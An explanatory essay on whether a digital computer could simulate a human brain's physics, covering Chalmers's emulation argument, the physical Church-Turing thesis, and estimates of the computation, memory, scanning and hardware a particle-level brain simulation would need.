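# Simulating a brain's physics versus running a mind efficiently on a digital computer

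## What is the argument from physical simulation, and what does it leave open?

According to the argument from physical simulation, a digital computer could do whatever a human mind does. A brain is a physical system, and its atoms obey the same laws as all other atoms. A computer can calculate how a physical system behaves as closely as its user likes. So a computer with enough memory and time could calculate what a particular brain does, including the sentences its owner would speak and the problems they would solve.

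The argument allows the computer "enough time", so it would hold even if the computer needed a thousand years to work out one second of thought. But people also use it in debates about superintelligence, meaning a system whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest, and speed is hard to ignore there. *Computation in Physical Systems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010), uses everyday machines to illustrate the difference between being slow and being unable to do a task at all. A supercomputer can finish in minutes a job that would take a laptop decades, while a pocket calculator cannot do some of the things a laptop does, even in principle. The argument from physical simulation is only about what a computer can do in principle, regardless of how long it takes.

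### The argument in steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's study of the idea that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, set out a version that he called the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

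In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, "before long" means within centuries, and defeaters are things like disasters or a decision not to build the system. Chalmers's use of "emulate" follows *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap for copying a brain into software. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour.

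Chalmers supported the premise about emulation by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and that simulating them closely enough is a way to emulate any machine. He also pointed out that science keeps improving both its understanding of biological machines and its ability to simulate them. The claim about microphysics, if true, establishes that a suitable calculation exists. But the premise is that people will be able to carry one out, which depends on the size of the calculation. Only the appeal to scientific progress addresses whether they will be able to, and it extrapolates from past improvements.

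Critics have attacked each premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thinking. John Searle and Ned Block accepted that a computer might emulate a brain but denied that the emulation would therefore have a mind. In reply to Searle and Block, Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of the argument. He reasoned that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

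Chalmers answered Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose by arguing that an artificial mind need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain exploits some exotic quantum process, engineers could build a device that exploits the same process. This reply defends artificial intelligence in general, but not minds on digital computers, so anyone who wants to run a mind on ordinary hardware still has to show that the brain does nothing uncomputable. Chalmers also left open the dualist objection that nonphysical processes help to drive behaviour and cannot be emulated, though he saw little evidence for it.

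Even a successful emulation would be only as intelligent as the brain it copied. Chalmers noted that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems, and he needed further premises to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. He also treated speed and intelligence as separate, so making a mind faster does not in itself make it more intelligent. But when he argued that superintelligence would follow *soon* after machines first surpassed people, he assumed that the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

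### What is theorem and what is conjecture

The claim that a computer can simulate any physical process has its roots in the Church-Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the mid-1930s. The thesis is that a Turing machine, an abstract device that works on symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, can carry out every effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method: it has finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and it requires no insight from that person. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine by following a description of it stored on the tape. Almost every modern digital computer has this logical design.

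Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that three very different definitions of "computable" pick out exactly the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis links those exact definitions to an informal idea, and Turing thought its status was "something between a theorem and a definition". Some later logicians have offered proofs of the thesis. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown with mathematical certainty that Turing's account of human calculation is correct, which a full proof would require.

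More important for brains, the thesis of the 1930s covers only what a person can calculate by rote, and a physical object might conceivably do something that no such person could. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy distinguished this thesis from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. The agreement among the three definitions is no evidence for that broader claim, because all three were attempts to capture rote calculation.

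Logic alone does not settle the matter either. A Turing machine that took one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two moments. It could then answer questions that no ordinary Turing machine can, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If such machines are impossible, the reason is physical. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017), in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, examined this and similar proposals and found that all of them relied on some unphysical resource. The accelerating machine, for instance, would need an exponentially growing range of energies.

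The version that the simulation argument needs is therefore the *physical* Church-Turing thesis: a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. Gandy proved a form of it from assumptions about the world, and Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restated his theorem with five of them:

- The laws are the same everywhere.
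- The laws are the same at all times.
- A finite region of space has only finitely many possible states.
- Information travels at a limited speed.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a resting state.

The proof divides time into steps and space into equal cubes, each with the same finite list of possible states. Because information travels at a limited speed, a cube's state at the next step depends only on the cubes near it. A finite table can therefore list the next state for every arrangement of neighbours, and because the laws of physics never vary, the same table works for every cube at every step. A Turing machine can apply the table cube by cube and step by step, for any length of time.

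This comes close to describing a particle-level simulation, which tracks every atom or smaller particle of a brain and updates them all in tiny time steps. The proof doesn't limit the number of cubes or ticks.

Arrighi and Dowek then showed that the theorem fails if any one of the five assumptions is dropped. One of the assumptions conflicts with quantum theory, in which even the simplest system, a qubit, has infinitely many possible states. So they proved a quantum version with a weaker assumption, roughly that a measurement on a finite region can have only finitely many outcomes, along with a technical restriction on the numbers that describe the region's states. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, as the physicist Michael Nielsen had pointed out, the postulates of quantum theory alone permit a process that would compute which programs stop. The theorems are proven, but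 whether nature meets their conditions is a question for physicists.

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, had already treated the thesis as a principle of physics, comparable to the conservation of energy. His principle is that a single universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite system that could physically exist. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell it apart from the system, even statistically. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate classical systems, whose quantities vary continuously, because it can only approximate them more and more closely. Deutsch described a quantum generalisation of the Turing machine and argued that it can perfectly simulate any realistic system whose measurements have finitely many outcomes. This machine computes no function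 on the whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot, although it can do certain tasks faster. Deutsch left undecided whether everything in nature can be simulated this way. He thought that the little physicists knew, including a limit on the number of states that fit inside a surface of given area, favoured the principle.

A simulation of a brain probably doesn't need to be perfect. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the simulation diverges from the original. But brains are also noisy and still work. If a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, the model follows a course that the brain might itself have taken. Simulating a brain "arbitrarily closely" is much more attainable if it means keeping errors below that noise.

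### From computable to feasible

Sandberg and Bostrom called the physical Church-Turing thesis the basis for brain emulation, but conceded that even if it is true, it does not show that the computation is feasible. Their list of assumptions therefore separates computability from simulation tractability. "Computability" means that a Turing machine could compute brain activity, or that any part it could not compute makes no difference to behaviour. "Simulation tractability" means that the model can run on a computer people could actually build.

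Computer scientists make the same distinction. Broersma and colleagues explain that computability concerns whether any algorithm exists for a problem, while complexity concerns how efficiently the algorithm solves it. A problem is hard if the time or memory it needs grows at least exponentially with its size. Hard problems are computable, but large examples can't be solved in practice. Quantum mechanics creates this difficulty for exact simulations of matter. Arrighi and Dowek remark that a person with pen and paper could simulate a quantum computer, but only very inefficiently.

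The Extended Church-Turing thesis, a stronger conjecture, does concern efficiency. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's formulation, if some hardware computes a function in time *T*, a Turing machine can compute it in time *T* raised to some fixed power. Quantum computers cast doubt on the thesis. Even if it were true, a simulation could still be far slower than the original hardware, since with a power of two a job of one million steps becomes a job of one trillion.

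Any estimate of feasibility needs units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a computer's speed in FLOP/s is the number of such operations it does per second. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computer time that one second of the simulated system's activity takes:

slowdown factor = FLOP needed per simulated second ÷ FLOP/s of the computer

As a made-up example, if a model needs a million billion FLOP for each simulated second and the computer does a thousand billion FLOP/s, the slowdown factor is 1,000. One simulated second takes almost 17 minutes. A factor of one means the simulation runs in real time. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the computer always runs at full speed and never waits for data.

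The fraction depends on the computer's speed and on the level of description, meaning the size of the parts that the model tracks. To simulate a pocket calculator working out 7 × 8, a programmer could model the movements of the electrons in its chip, which would take a vast number of operations. She could instead treat each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Or she could write a program that multiplies seven by eight, which takes one operation. All three give the right answer, but the transistor model also reproduces the calculator's way of rounding long decimals, and only a model that includes the physics of the electronics would show what happens as the battery runs down.

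Sandberg and Bostrom use a similar example to distinguish emulating a system from only imitating its results. An emulation reproduces the system's internal causal workings at some chosen level. Software that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with stored information but ignores the electronics, because simulating them would be inefficient and add little of interest. A faithful copy of an analogue video effect, however, may need to include the electronics in detail. By analogy, an efficient implementation of a mind is a program that does the information processing a mind needs without calculating the underlying physics. It might emulate the brain at a higher level, as the transistor model emulates the calculator, or it might resemble the bare multiplication and share no inner workings with a brain.

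A simulation of a calculator can ignore the electrons because calculators have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large, slow processes can be predicted without tracking the small, fast ones beneath them. Engineers design digital chips to have this property, but nobody designed the brain, and some natural systems lack it. In a turbulent fluid, for example, small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and the whole organ, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it did not.

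Their roadmap lists eleven levels, from quantum interactions between molecules up to whole functional modules. It describes a trade-off in which lower-level models need far more computing power but less understanding, because the basic mechanics of atoms is well understood while the computational roles of brain areas are not.

### Three separate claims

The simulation argument tends to run together three claims that need different evidence:

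- **A computer can compute a mind.** Some program, given unlimited time and memory, would do what a human mind does. The physical Church-Turing thesis bears on this claim.
- **A computer can compute a mind fast.** Some program would do it at or near real time on hardware that people could build. Evidence for this has to come from operation counts, the limits of hardware and the level of detail that a mind requires.
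- **People can find the fast program.** A program can exist without anyone knowing how to write it, or how to train a system that amounts to it.

Someone can accept one of these without accepting the next. Chalmers was confident that a computer could in principle do the job, but he wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software rather than hardware, because researchers still had to find the right algorithms. Others are more pessimistic. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, deny that anyone can obtain an adequate model of the mind.

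*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems with subjective experience. The median respondent put the probability that such systems are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that anyone will ever create one at 73%. The difference reflects technical difficulty, but also the chance that catastrophes, regulation or a deliberate choice not to build such systems will prevent their creation. The survey asked about experience rather than intelligence, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leaned towards people who take digital minds seriously. Respondents rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to support experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, which developers build without copying a brain.

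## How much computation would a particle-level simulation of a brain need?

A particle-level simulation repeats one small calculation for every particle at every time step. The total number of operations per simulated second is the number of particles, times the operations per particle per step, times the number of steps in a second. The particle count and step length have a solid basis in physics. The number of operations per particle is closer to a guess, but no plausible error in it would bring the simulation anywhere near real time.

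### Counting the parts

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, and most of that is water. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, so 1.4 kg of pure water would contain about 4.7 × 10²⁵. (10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros.) Each molecule has three atoms, which makes about 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms. The fats and proteins in a real brain change this only a little, so a brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms.

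Protons and neutrons account for nearly all of an atom's mass, and each weighs about 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, so a 1.4 kg brain contains about 8 × 10²⁶ of them. Each contains three quarks, which makes 2.5 × 10²⁷ quarks. The brain also has one electron for every proton, or about 5 × 10²⁶, bringing the total to some 3 × 10²⁷ quarks and electrons. Counting three quarks per proton or neutron is a simplification, because other quarks constantly appear and vanish inside these particles, along with the gluons that bind them.

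### One step of molecular dynamics

The cheapest standard way to follow individual atoms is molecular dynamics, which treats each atom as a classical body with a definite position and speed. Jones, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules*, describe the cycle that such a program repeats:

1. It works out the forces from chemical bonds. A bond acts as a spring, and further terms resist bending the angle between two bonds or twisting a chain of four atoms.
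2. It works out the forces between atoms that share no bond. These are electrical attraction and repulsion, plus the van der Waals force, a weak attraction that turns into strong repulsion when two atoms come too close.
3. It divides the total force on each atom by the atom's mass to get an acceleration.
4. It moves every atom to a new position and starts again.

A common rule for the last step is the Verlet method:

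next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Without any force, the atom would cover the same distance as it did in the step before. The acceleration term changes its course.

Each atom has only a few bonds, so the bond forces take little computation. The other forces can act between any two atoms, and 10²⁶ atoms form about 5 × 10⁵¹ pairs. No program calculates all of them. Programmers usually ignore van der Waals forces beyond 1 to 1.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Electrical forces weaken too slowly with distance to be ignored in the same way, so a method called Particle Mesh Ewald spreads the charges over a regular grid, calculates their long-range effect there, and uses the result to find the force on each atom. The amount of computation then grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms. Jones and colleagues identify the forces between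 unbonded atoms as the main bottleneck even with such shortcuts.

Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so an atom has some 400 neighbours within one nanometre. Calculating the interaction between two atoms takes a few tens of operations, and each result applies to both atoms. The rough total is several thousand operations per atom per time step.

A standard molecular dynamics model of a brain would also leave out the chemistry that keeps the brain running. The method takes the strengths of its forces from experiments and from quantum calculations on small fragments of molecules. As *In pursuit of an accurate spatial and temporal model of biomolecules* explains, it represents bonds as perfect springs, which cannot break. But a living brain breaks bonds all the time. Its cells get energy by splitting ATP, and its enzymes take neurotransmitters apart. Some programs do allow reactions,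 but they need more computation per atom.

### Why the steps must be so short

A hydrogen atom bonded to an oxygen atom vibrates about once every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The program calculates the force once per step and treats it as constant until the next. If a step lasts longer than about a third of a vibration, the Verlet method makes the atom overshoot further each time, and the error grows without limit. An accurate result takes around ten steps per vibration, so the usual step is about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, or one femtosecond. Jones and colleagues attribute this choice to numerical stability and the quality of the simulation. Holding the fastest-vibrating bonds rigid allows steps a few times longer.

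One simulated second therefore takes about 10¹⁵ steps, which must run in order because each starts from the positions the previous one produced. The first molecular dynamics simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered 9.2 × 10⁻¹² seconds of a small protein's motion in a vacuum, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. At one femtosecond per step, that is 9,200 steps. Many important events in a nerve cell, such as the opening of a membrane channel, take between a millisecond and a second, or 10¹² to 10¹⁵ steps.

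### The cost at eleven levels of description

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing needed to emulate a human brain at each of the eleven levels in their roadmap. Each level from the metabolome down to protein complexes adds detail to the one above it. The question marks are in the original.

| Level | What the model tracks | Number of parts | FLOP per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
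|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing | 100–1,000? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | ? | ? | ? |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10⁸ groups, 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of single neurons and the state of their connections | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
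| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10³ per compartment | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
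| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | About 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer molecules that carry quantum states | Counted in qubits | 10¹³–10²⁰ | ? |

Two of the rows have totals that don't match their inputs. For the spiking network, 10¹⁵ connections times 10 operations times 10³ steps is 10¹⁹, but Sandberg and Bostrom printed 10¹⁸. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' survey of such estimates, repeats the smaller figure. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10³ operations per compartment per *millisecond*, which would make 10²¹. Their total of 10²² is correct only if each compartment takes 10³ operations at each of the ten steps in a millisecond. Errors of this size matter for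 models of neurons, which real machines may be able to run, but they make no practical difference at the level of molecules.

The calculation for single molecules is:

10²⁵ molecules × 10³ FLOP × 10¹⁵ steps per second = 10⁴³ FLOP/s

Simulating single molecules takes 10¹³ times as much computation as the level just above it in the table, by far the largest jump. The larger number of parts accounts for a factor of only 10⁴. The other factor of 10⁹ comes from the shorter time steps needed to capture the molecules' vibrations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) summarises the roadmap's estimates as a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves out the single-molecule row.

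### The slowdown factor

A computer that does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would run the simulation slower than real time by a factor of 10⁴³ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10²⁵. That computer is a little under half as fast as the top machine in the June TOP500 (2026) ranking of supercomputers, going by measured speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so one simulated second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

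A single time step, which advances the simulation by one femtosecond, takes 10²⁵ × 10³ = 10²⁸ operations. The same computer would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or just over 300 years, to complete it.

Simulating even one neuron this way would require too much computation to be practical. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, so each neuron has about 10¹⁴ molecules, which would require 10³² FLOP/s to simulate. A computer running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about three million years to simulate one second of one neuron's activity. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that it currently seems unrealistic to emulate even a single neuron at the atomic level for any useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to help indirectly, by supplying data about ion channels for simpler models of neurons.

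### How wrong could the estimate be?

Sandberg and Bostrom described their counts of parts as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The step length is the most reliable of the three factors in their single-molecule estimate, because it follows from how fast bonds vibrate. Their count of 10²⁵ molecules is low, since the brain's water alone contains three or four times that many. Their figure of 10³ operations per molecule is a round guess and also looks low. Using 10²⁶ atoms and several thousand operations per atom gives nearly 10⁴⁵ FLOP/s, about a hundred times their total. A model that allowed chemical reactions would need even more computation.

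Shortcuts for distant atoms already reduce the computation by a factor of about 10²³, from the roughly 10⁵³ operations per step needed to calculate every pair of atoms. Better methods may reduce it further, but a particle-level simulation by definition updates every atom at every step, which takes at least one operation per atom. With 10²⁶ atoms and 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second, the minimum is 10⁴¹ FLOP/s. Even if the steps were ten times longer, which is more than rigid bonds allow, the minimum would be 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s. The slowdown factor would then be 10²², and one simulated second would take 300 trillion years.

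Such a simulation would therefore be hopelessly slow on a machine of this speed, even if the inputs were wrong by as much as seems plausible. This conclusion applies only to programs that track every atom, not to the higher-level models that scale separation would allow.

### Electrons and exact quantum states

Electrons in atoms obey quantum mechanics, so treating atoms as classical bodies is only an approximation. With known methods, the computation needed to simulate many quantum particles exactly on a digital computer generally grows exponentially with the number of particles.

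A set of *n* parts that each have two possible states, such as qubits, has 2ⁿ joint arrangements. Two parts have four (00, 01, 10 and 11), and three have eight. A classical system is in only one arrangement at a time, which a program can store with *n* digits. But a quantum system can be in a combination of all the arrangements at once, so its exact state includes a separate number, called an amplitude, for each of them, and every added part doubles the number of amplitudes.

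With 50 parts, the list has 2⁵⁰ entries, about 10¹⁵. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues ran a simulation of this size on the JUPITER machine in Germany (*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, 2025). At full precision each amplitude takes 16 bytes, so the whole state would have filled 16,384 tebibytes of memory (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), eight times as much as they could use. They instead stored each amplitude in two bytes, which lost some precision and took more time, and spread the list over 16,384 processors. An operation on a single qubit generally changes the entire list.

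With 300 parts, the list has 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no memory could hold the list even if every atom stored a billion entries. For 10²⁶ parts, just writing the *number* of entries would take 3 × 10²⁵ digits.

This explosion applies to exact simulations of arbitrary quantum states, but many real states are simpler. De Raedt and colleagues note that other methods can handle up to 100 qubits when the parts are only weakly entangled (their states are largely independent of one another) or when the user wants only a small fraction of the amplitudes. These methods do not work for every system. A quantum computer could hold the state of *n* such parts in *n* qubits, but that would require different hardware.

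Chemists avoid the full list by approximating. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move far more slowly, so chemists usually calculate how the electrons settle around stationary nuclei, then move the nuclei a little and repeat. *T-cell epitope prediction and immune complex simulation using molecular dynamics* explains this approach, called the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, and describes many quantum methods as too demanding for molecules with thousands of atoms. Faster computers have since raised that limit.

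The computation required still rises steeply with the number of electrons. Density functional theory is the most widely used method, and in its usual form the computation grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the electrons takes eight times as much work. With CCSD(T), a more accurate method, it grows with the seventh power, so doubling the electrons takes 128 times as much. A brain has about 5 × 10²⁶ electrons, so density functional theory would need about 10⁸⁰ operations for a single time step.

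In practice, a simulation would avoid methods whose computation grows with the cube of the number of atoms. In most biological matter, an electron's behaviour depends mainly on its immediate surroundings, and some versions of density functional theory use this to make computation grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. Each atom still needs far more computation than in molecular dynamics. A simulation that followed the electrons' own rapid motion, instead of letting them settle, would also need time steps of around 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, so it would need a thousand times as many.

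### Quarks

Simulating quarks would require even shorter time steps. Light crosses a proton in about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and the quarks inside move at close to the speed of light, so each step would have to be 10⁻²⁴ seconds or less. That is a billion times as many steps as in molecular dynamics, and 10,000 times the upper end of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for their quantum level. At one operation per quark per step, simulating a brain would take more than 10⁵¹ FLOP/s.

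The actual computation needed per quark is far higher. Physicists calculate the behaviour of quarks with lattice QCD, which represents space and time as a grid of points and computes the quark and gluon fields on it. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) describes a planned calculation with a grid spacing of 0.04 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres) in a box 10 femtometres wide. The grid has 256 points along each side and 512 in the time direction, which makes 8.6 billion points in all. That calculation alone needs computers at least ten times more capable than one that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The box has room for one small atomic nucleus, and a brain contains 10²⁶ nuclei.

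According to *Lattice QCD*, a lattice QCD program uses a random process to generate a large, representative sample of possible fields. Physicists then average over the sample to calculate quantities such as particle masses. The program doesn't show quarks moving over time. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012) describes lattice QCD research as "the nascent science of universe simulation", but the regions it simulates are still thousands of times narrower than an atom.

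### Memory and the starting state

A simulation also has to store data about each particle. For the single-molecule level, Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 31 bytes per molecule: 2 for its type, 14 for its position, 14 for its velocity and 1 for its state. At that rate, 10²⁵ molecules would take 3.1 × 10²⁶ bytes, or 310 trillion terabytes. El Capitan, one of the largest supercomputers, has about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes of fast memory according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so the data would fill the fast memory of nearly 60 billion such machines.

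The 14 bytes for position are ample, since they can locate a molecule to within about a trillionth of a metre. But 31 bytes cannot describe the shape of a protein with thousands of atoms, or even the orientation of a water molecule. Storing every atom separately would take about ten times as much memory.

To copy a particular person's brain, somebody has to measure it to get the data that goes in that memory. The most detailed scans of brain tissue today come from electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain at a resolution of 20 nanometres, roughly what it takes to trace the connections between neurons, would produce 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. Each voxel would contain about 800,000 atoms.

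Scanning is slow even at that resolution. By their estimate, twenty of the best current microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. At the same rate, scanning a human brain at 20 nanometres would take more than 1,000 years. Recording one voxel per atom would take hundreds of millions of years, if the microscopes could do it at all. The brain must also be dead, chemically preserved and cut into thin slices, so the scan cannot record what the water molecules and ions were doing while it was alive.

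A central objection to the argument from physical simulation in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if these were known. A simulation would need the exact forces among roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their initial quantum state, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded part of this in a footnote, writing that at the quantum level the main obstacle may be fundamental limits on scanning rather than computing power. Measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, so no scanner could read out the complete quantum state of a single brain.

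The objection is strong against an exact copy of one brain at one moment, but weaker against a simulation that only has to behave like a brain, which doesn't need the true position and speed of every molecule. Programmers who simulate a protein draw its atoms' starting velocities at random from the range typical at the right temperature, rather than measuring them. Simulated molecules also behave chaotically, so Jones and colleagues warn against taking the exact motions in any one run literally. Researchers want a run to give a fair sample of what the molecules tend to do.

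A brain simulation could fill in its water in the same way, but it would still need the right proteins in the right places and the right connections between cells. For a particular person, those details would have to come from a scan, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current maps of neural connections contain little information about molecules.

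## Could better hardware make a particle-level simulation fast enough?

Today's fastest supercomputer would run a particle-level simulation of a brain more than 10²⁴ times slower than real time. Better hardware can narrow this gap, but it is limited by the heat that ordinary computers must give off and by the need to run the time steps one after another. A simple extrapolation of the growth in computing power closes the gap within a human lifetime, but it leaves out both limits.

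### What today's machines achieve

The most powerful computer on the November 2026 TOP500 list is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A brain simulation estimated to need 10⁴³ FLOP/s would run about 5 × 10²⁴ times slower than real time on it. However, the list ranks computers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a task that suits these machines unusually well. On another benchmark, which uses memory less regularly, LineShine reaches only a hundredth of that speed.

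Published molecular dynamics runs provide a check that doesn't depend on counting FLOP. The unit is the atom-step, which is one atom moved forward by one time step. Simulating a brain of 10²⁶ atoms in real time, at 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second, requires 10⁴¹ atom-steps per second.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all of LineShine to simulate 1.34 trillion atoms of a magnetic iron-germanium compound (*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling*). The simulated block was about 3 micrometres long, smaller than the body of a typical neuron, and each time step took about 24 seconds. They also simulated about a trillion atoms of water, at about 15 seconds per step. Another team simulated 1.23 trillion atoms in 2025 on Aurora, an American supercomputer.

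*SMC-AI* (2026) describes a simulation of four trillion atoms. The simulation used a Monte Carlo method, which tries random changes and keeps or rejects each one based on how it affects the energy. This method shows which arrangements of atoms are likely, but not how the atoms move from one arrangement to the next.

Other machines simulate far fewer atoms at far higher speed. Shaw, Adams and colleagues (2021) reported that Anton 3, a supercomputer built only to simulate biological molecules, can in a day simulate more than 100 microseconds of the motion of a million atoms, using 512 processing nodes. In *Breaking the mold*, Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) used a single Cerebras chip the size of a dinner plate, with 850,000 small processors called cores. An earlier run on the same kind of chip simulated 800,000 atoms of the metal tantalum. That run was 457 times as fast as Frontier,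 a supercomputer that does more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to LLNL, one of the American national laboratories behind the work.

| Machine and material | Atoms | Steps per second | Atom-steps per second | Simulated time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, magnetic compound (2026) | 1.34 × 10¹² | 0.04 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 picoseconds |
| LineShine, water (2026) | 1.0 × 10¹² | 0.07 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 6 picoseconds |
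| Anton 3, biological molecules (2021) | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 460,000 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 100 microseconds |
| Cerebras chip, tantalum (2024) | 8 × 10⁵ | 704,225 | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 61 microseconds |
| Cerebras chip, faster run (2024) | 2 × 10⁵ | 1,144,000 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 99 microseconds |

(A picosecond is a millionth of a microsecond. The conversions between steps and simulated time assume steps of 2.5 femtoseconds for Anton 3 and one femtosecond for the others.)

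The highest rate in the table is 5.6 × 10¹¹ atom-steps per second, so a brain simulation would run slower than real time by a factor of 10⁴¹ ÷ (5.6 × 10¹¹), or about 2 × 10²⁹. One simulated second would take 6 × 10²¹ years. The Cerebras runs used a simple model of metals in which each tantalum atom interacts with only 14 others, but water and proteins need more computation per atom.

LineShine's measured rate for water gives a slowdown factor of 1.5 × 10³⁰, about 300,000 times worse than the estimate from its benchmark speed. Part of the reason is that the magnetic simulation ran at only about 2% of the machine's theoretical peak, because the processors spent much of their time fetching data about neighbouring atoms. The force model was also elaborate. The reported speeds imply that it took nearly 900,000 FLOP per atom-step, compared with several thousand for a standard model. A simpler model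 might run 100 or more times faster on the same machine, but a 100-fold gain would still leave a slowdown factor of 1.5 × 10²⁸.

Combining many chips wouldn't make the simulation fast enough either. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports 100 million atom-steps per second on a single GPU. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the largest known AI data centres have the combined computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. If each GPU reached the same rate and they worked together perfectly, they would do 1.6 × 10¹⁵ atom-steps per second, and the slowdown factor would still be 6 × 10²⁵.

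### More processors add atoms, not speed

The Cerebras chip simulated 8 × 10⁵ atoms at about 700,000 steps per second. To simulate a brain, it would need to handle about 10²⁰ times as many atoms and run the steps about 10⁹ times faster. Someone with unlimited money could buy enough chips to handle the extra atoms, because different chips can work on different regions of the brain at the same time. But buying more chips would not provide the extra speed, because each step needs the results of the one before.

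Supercomputers usually divide the simulated space into blocks and give each processor one block. At every step, neighbouring processors have to exchange the positions of atoms near their shared boundaries. With more processors, each has fewer atoms and finishes its calculations sooner, but the messages take about as long as before. Eventually the machine spends most of each step waiting for messages, and adding processors makes the simulation almost no faster.

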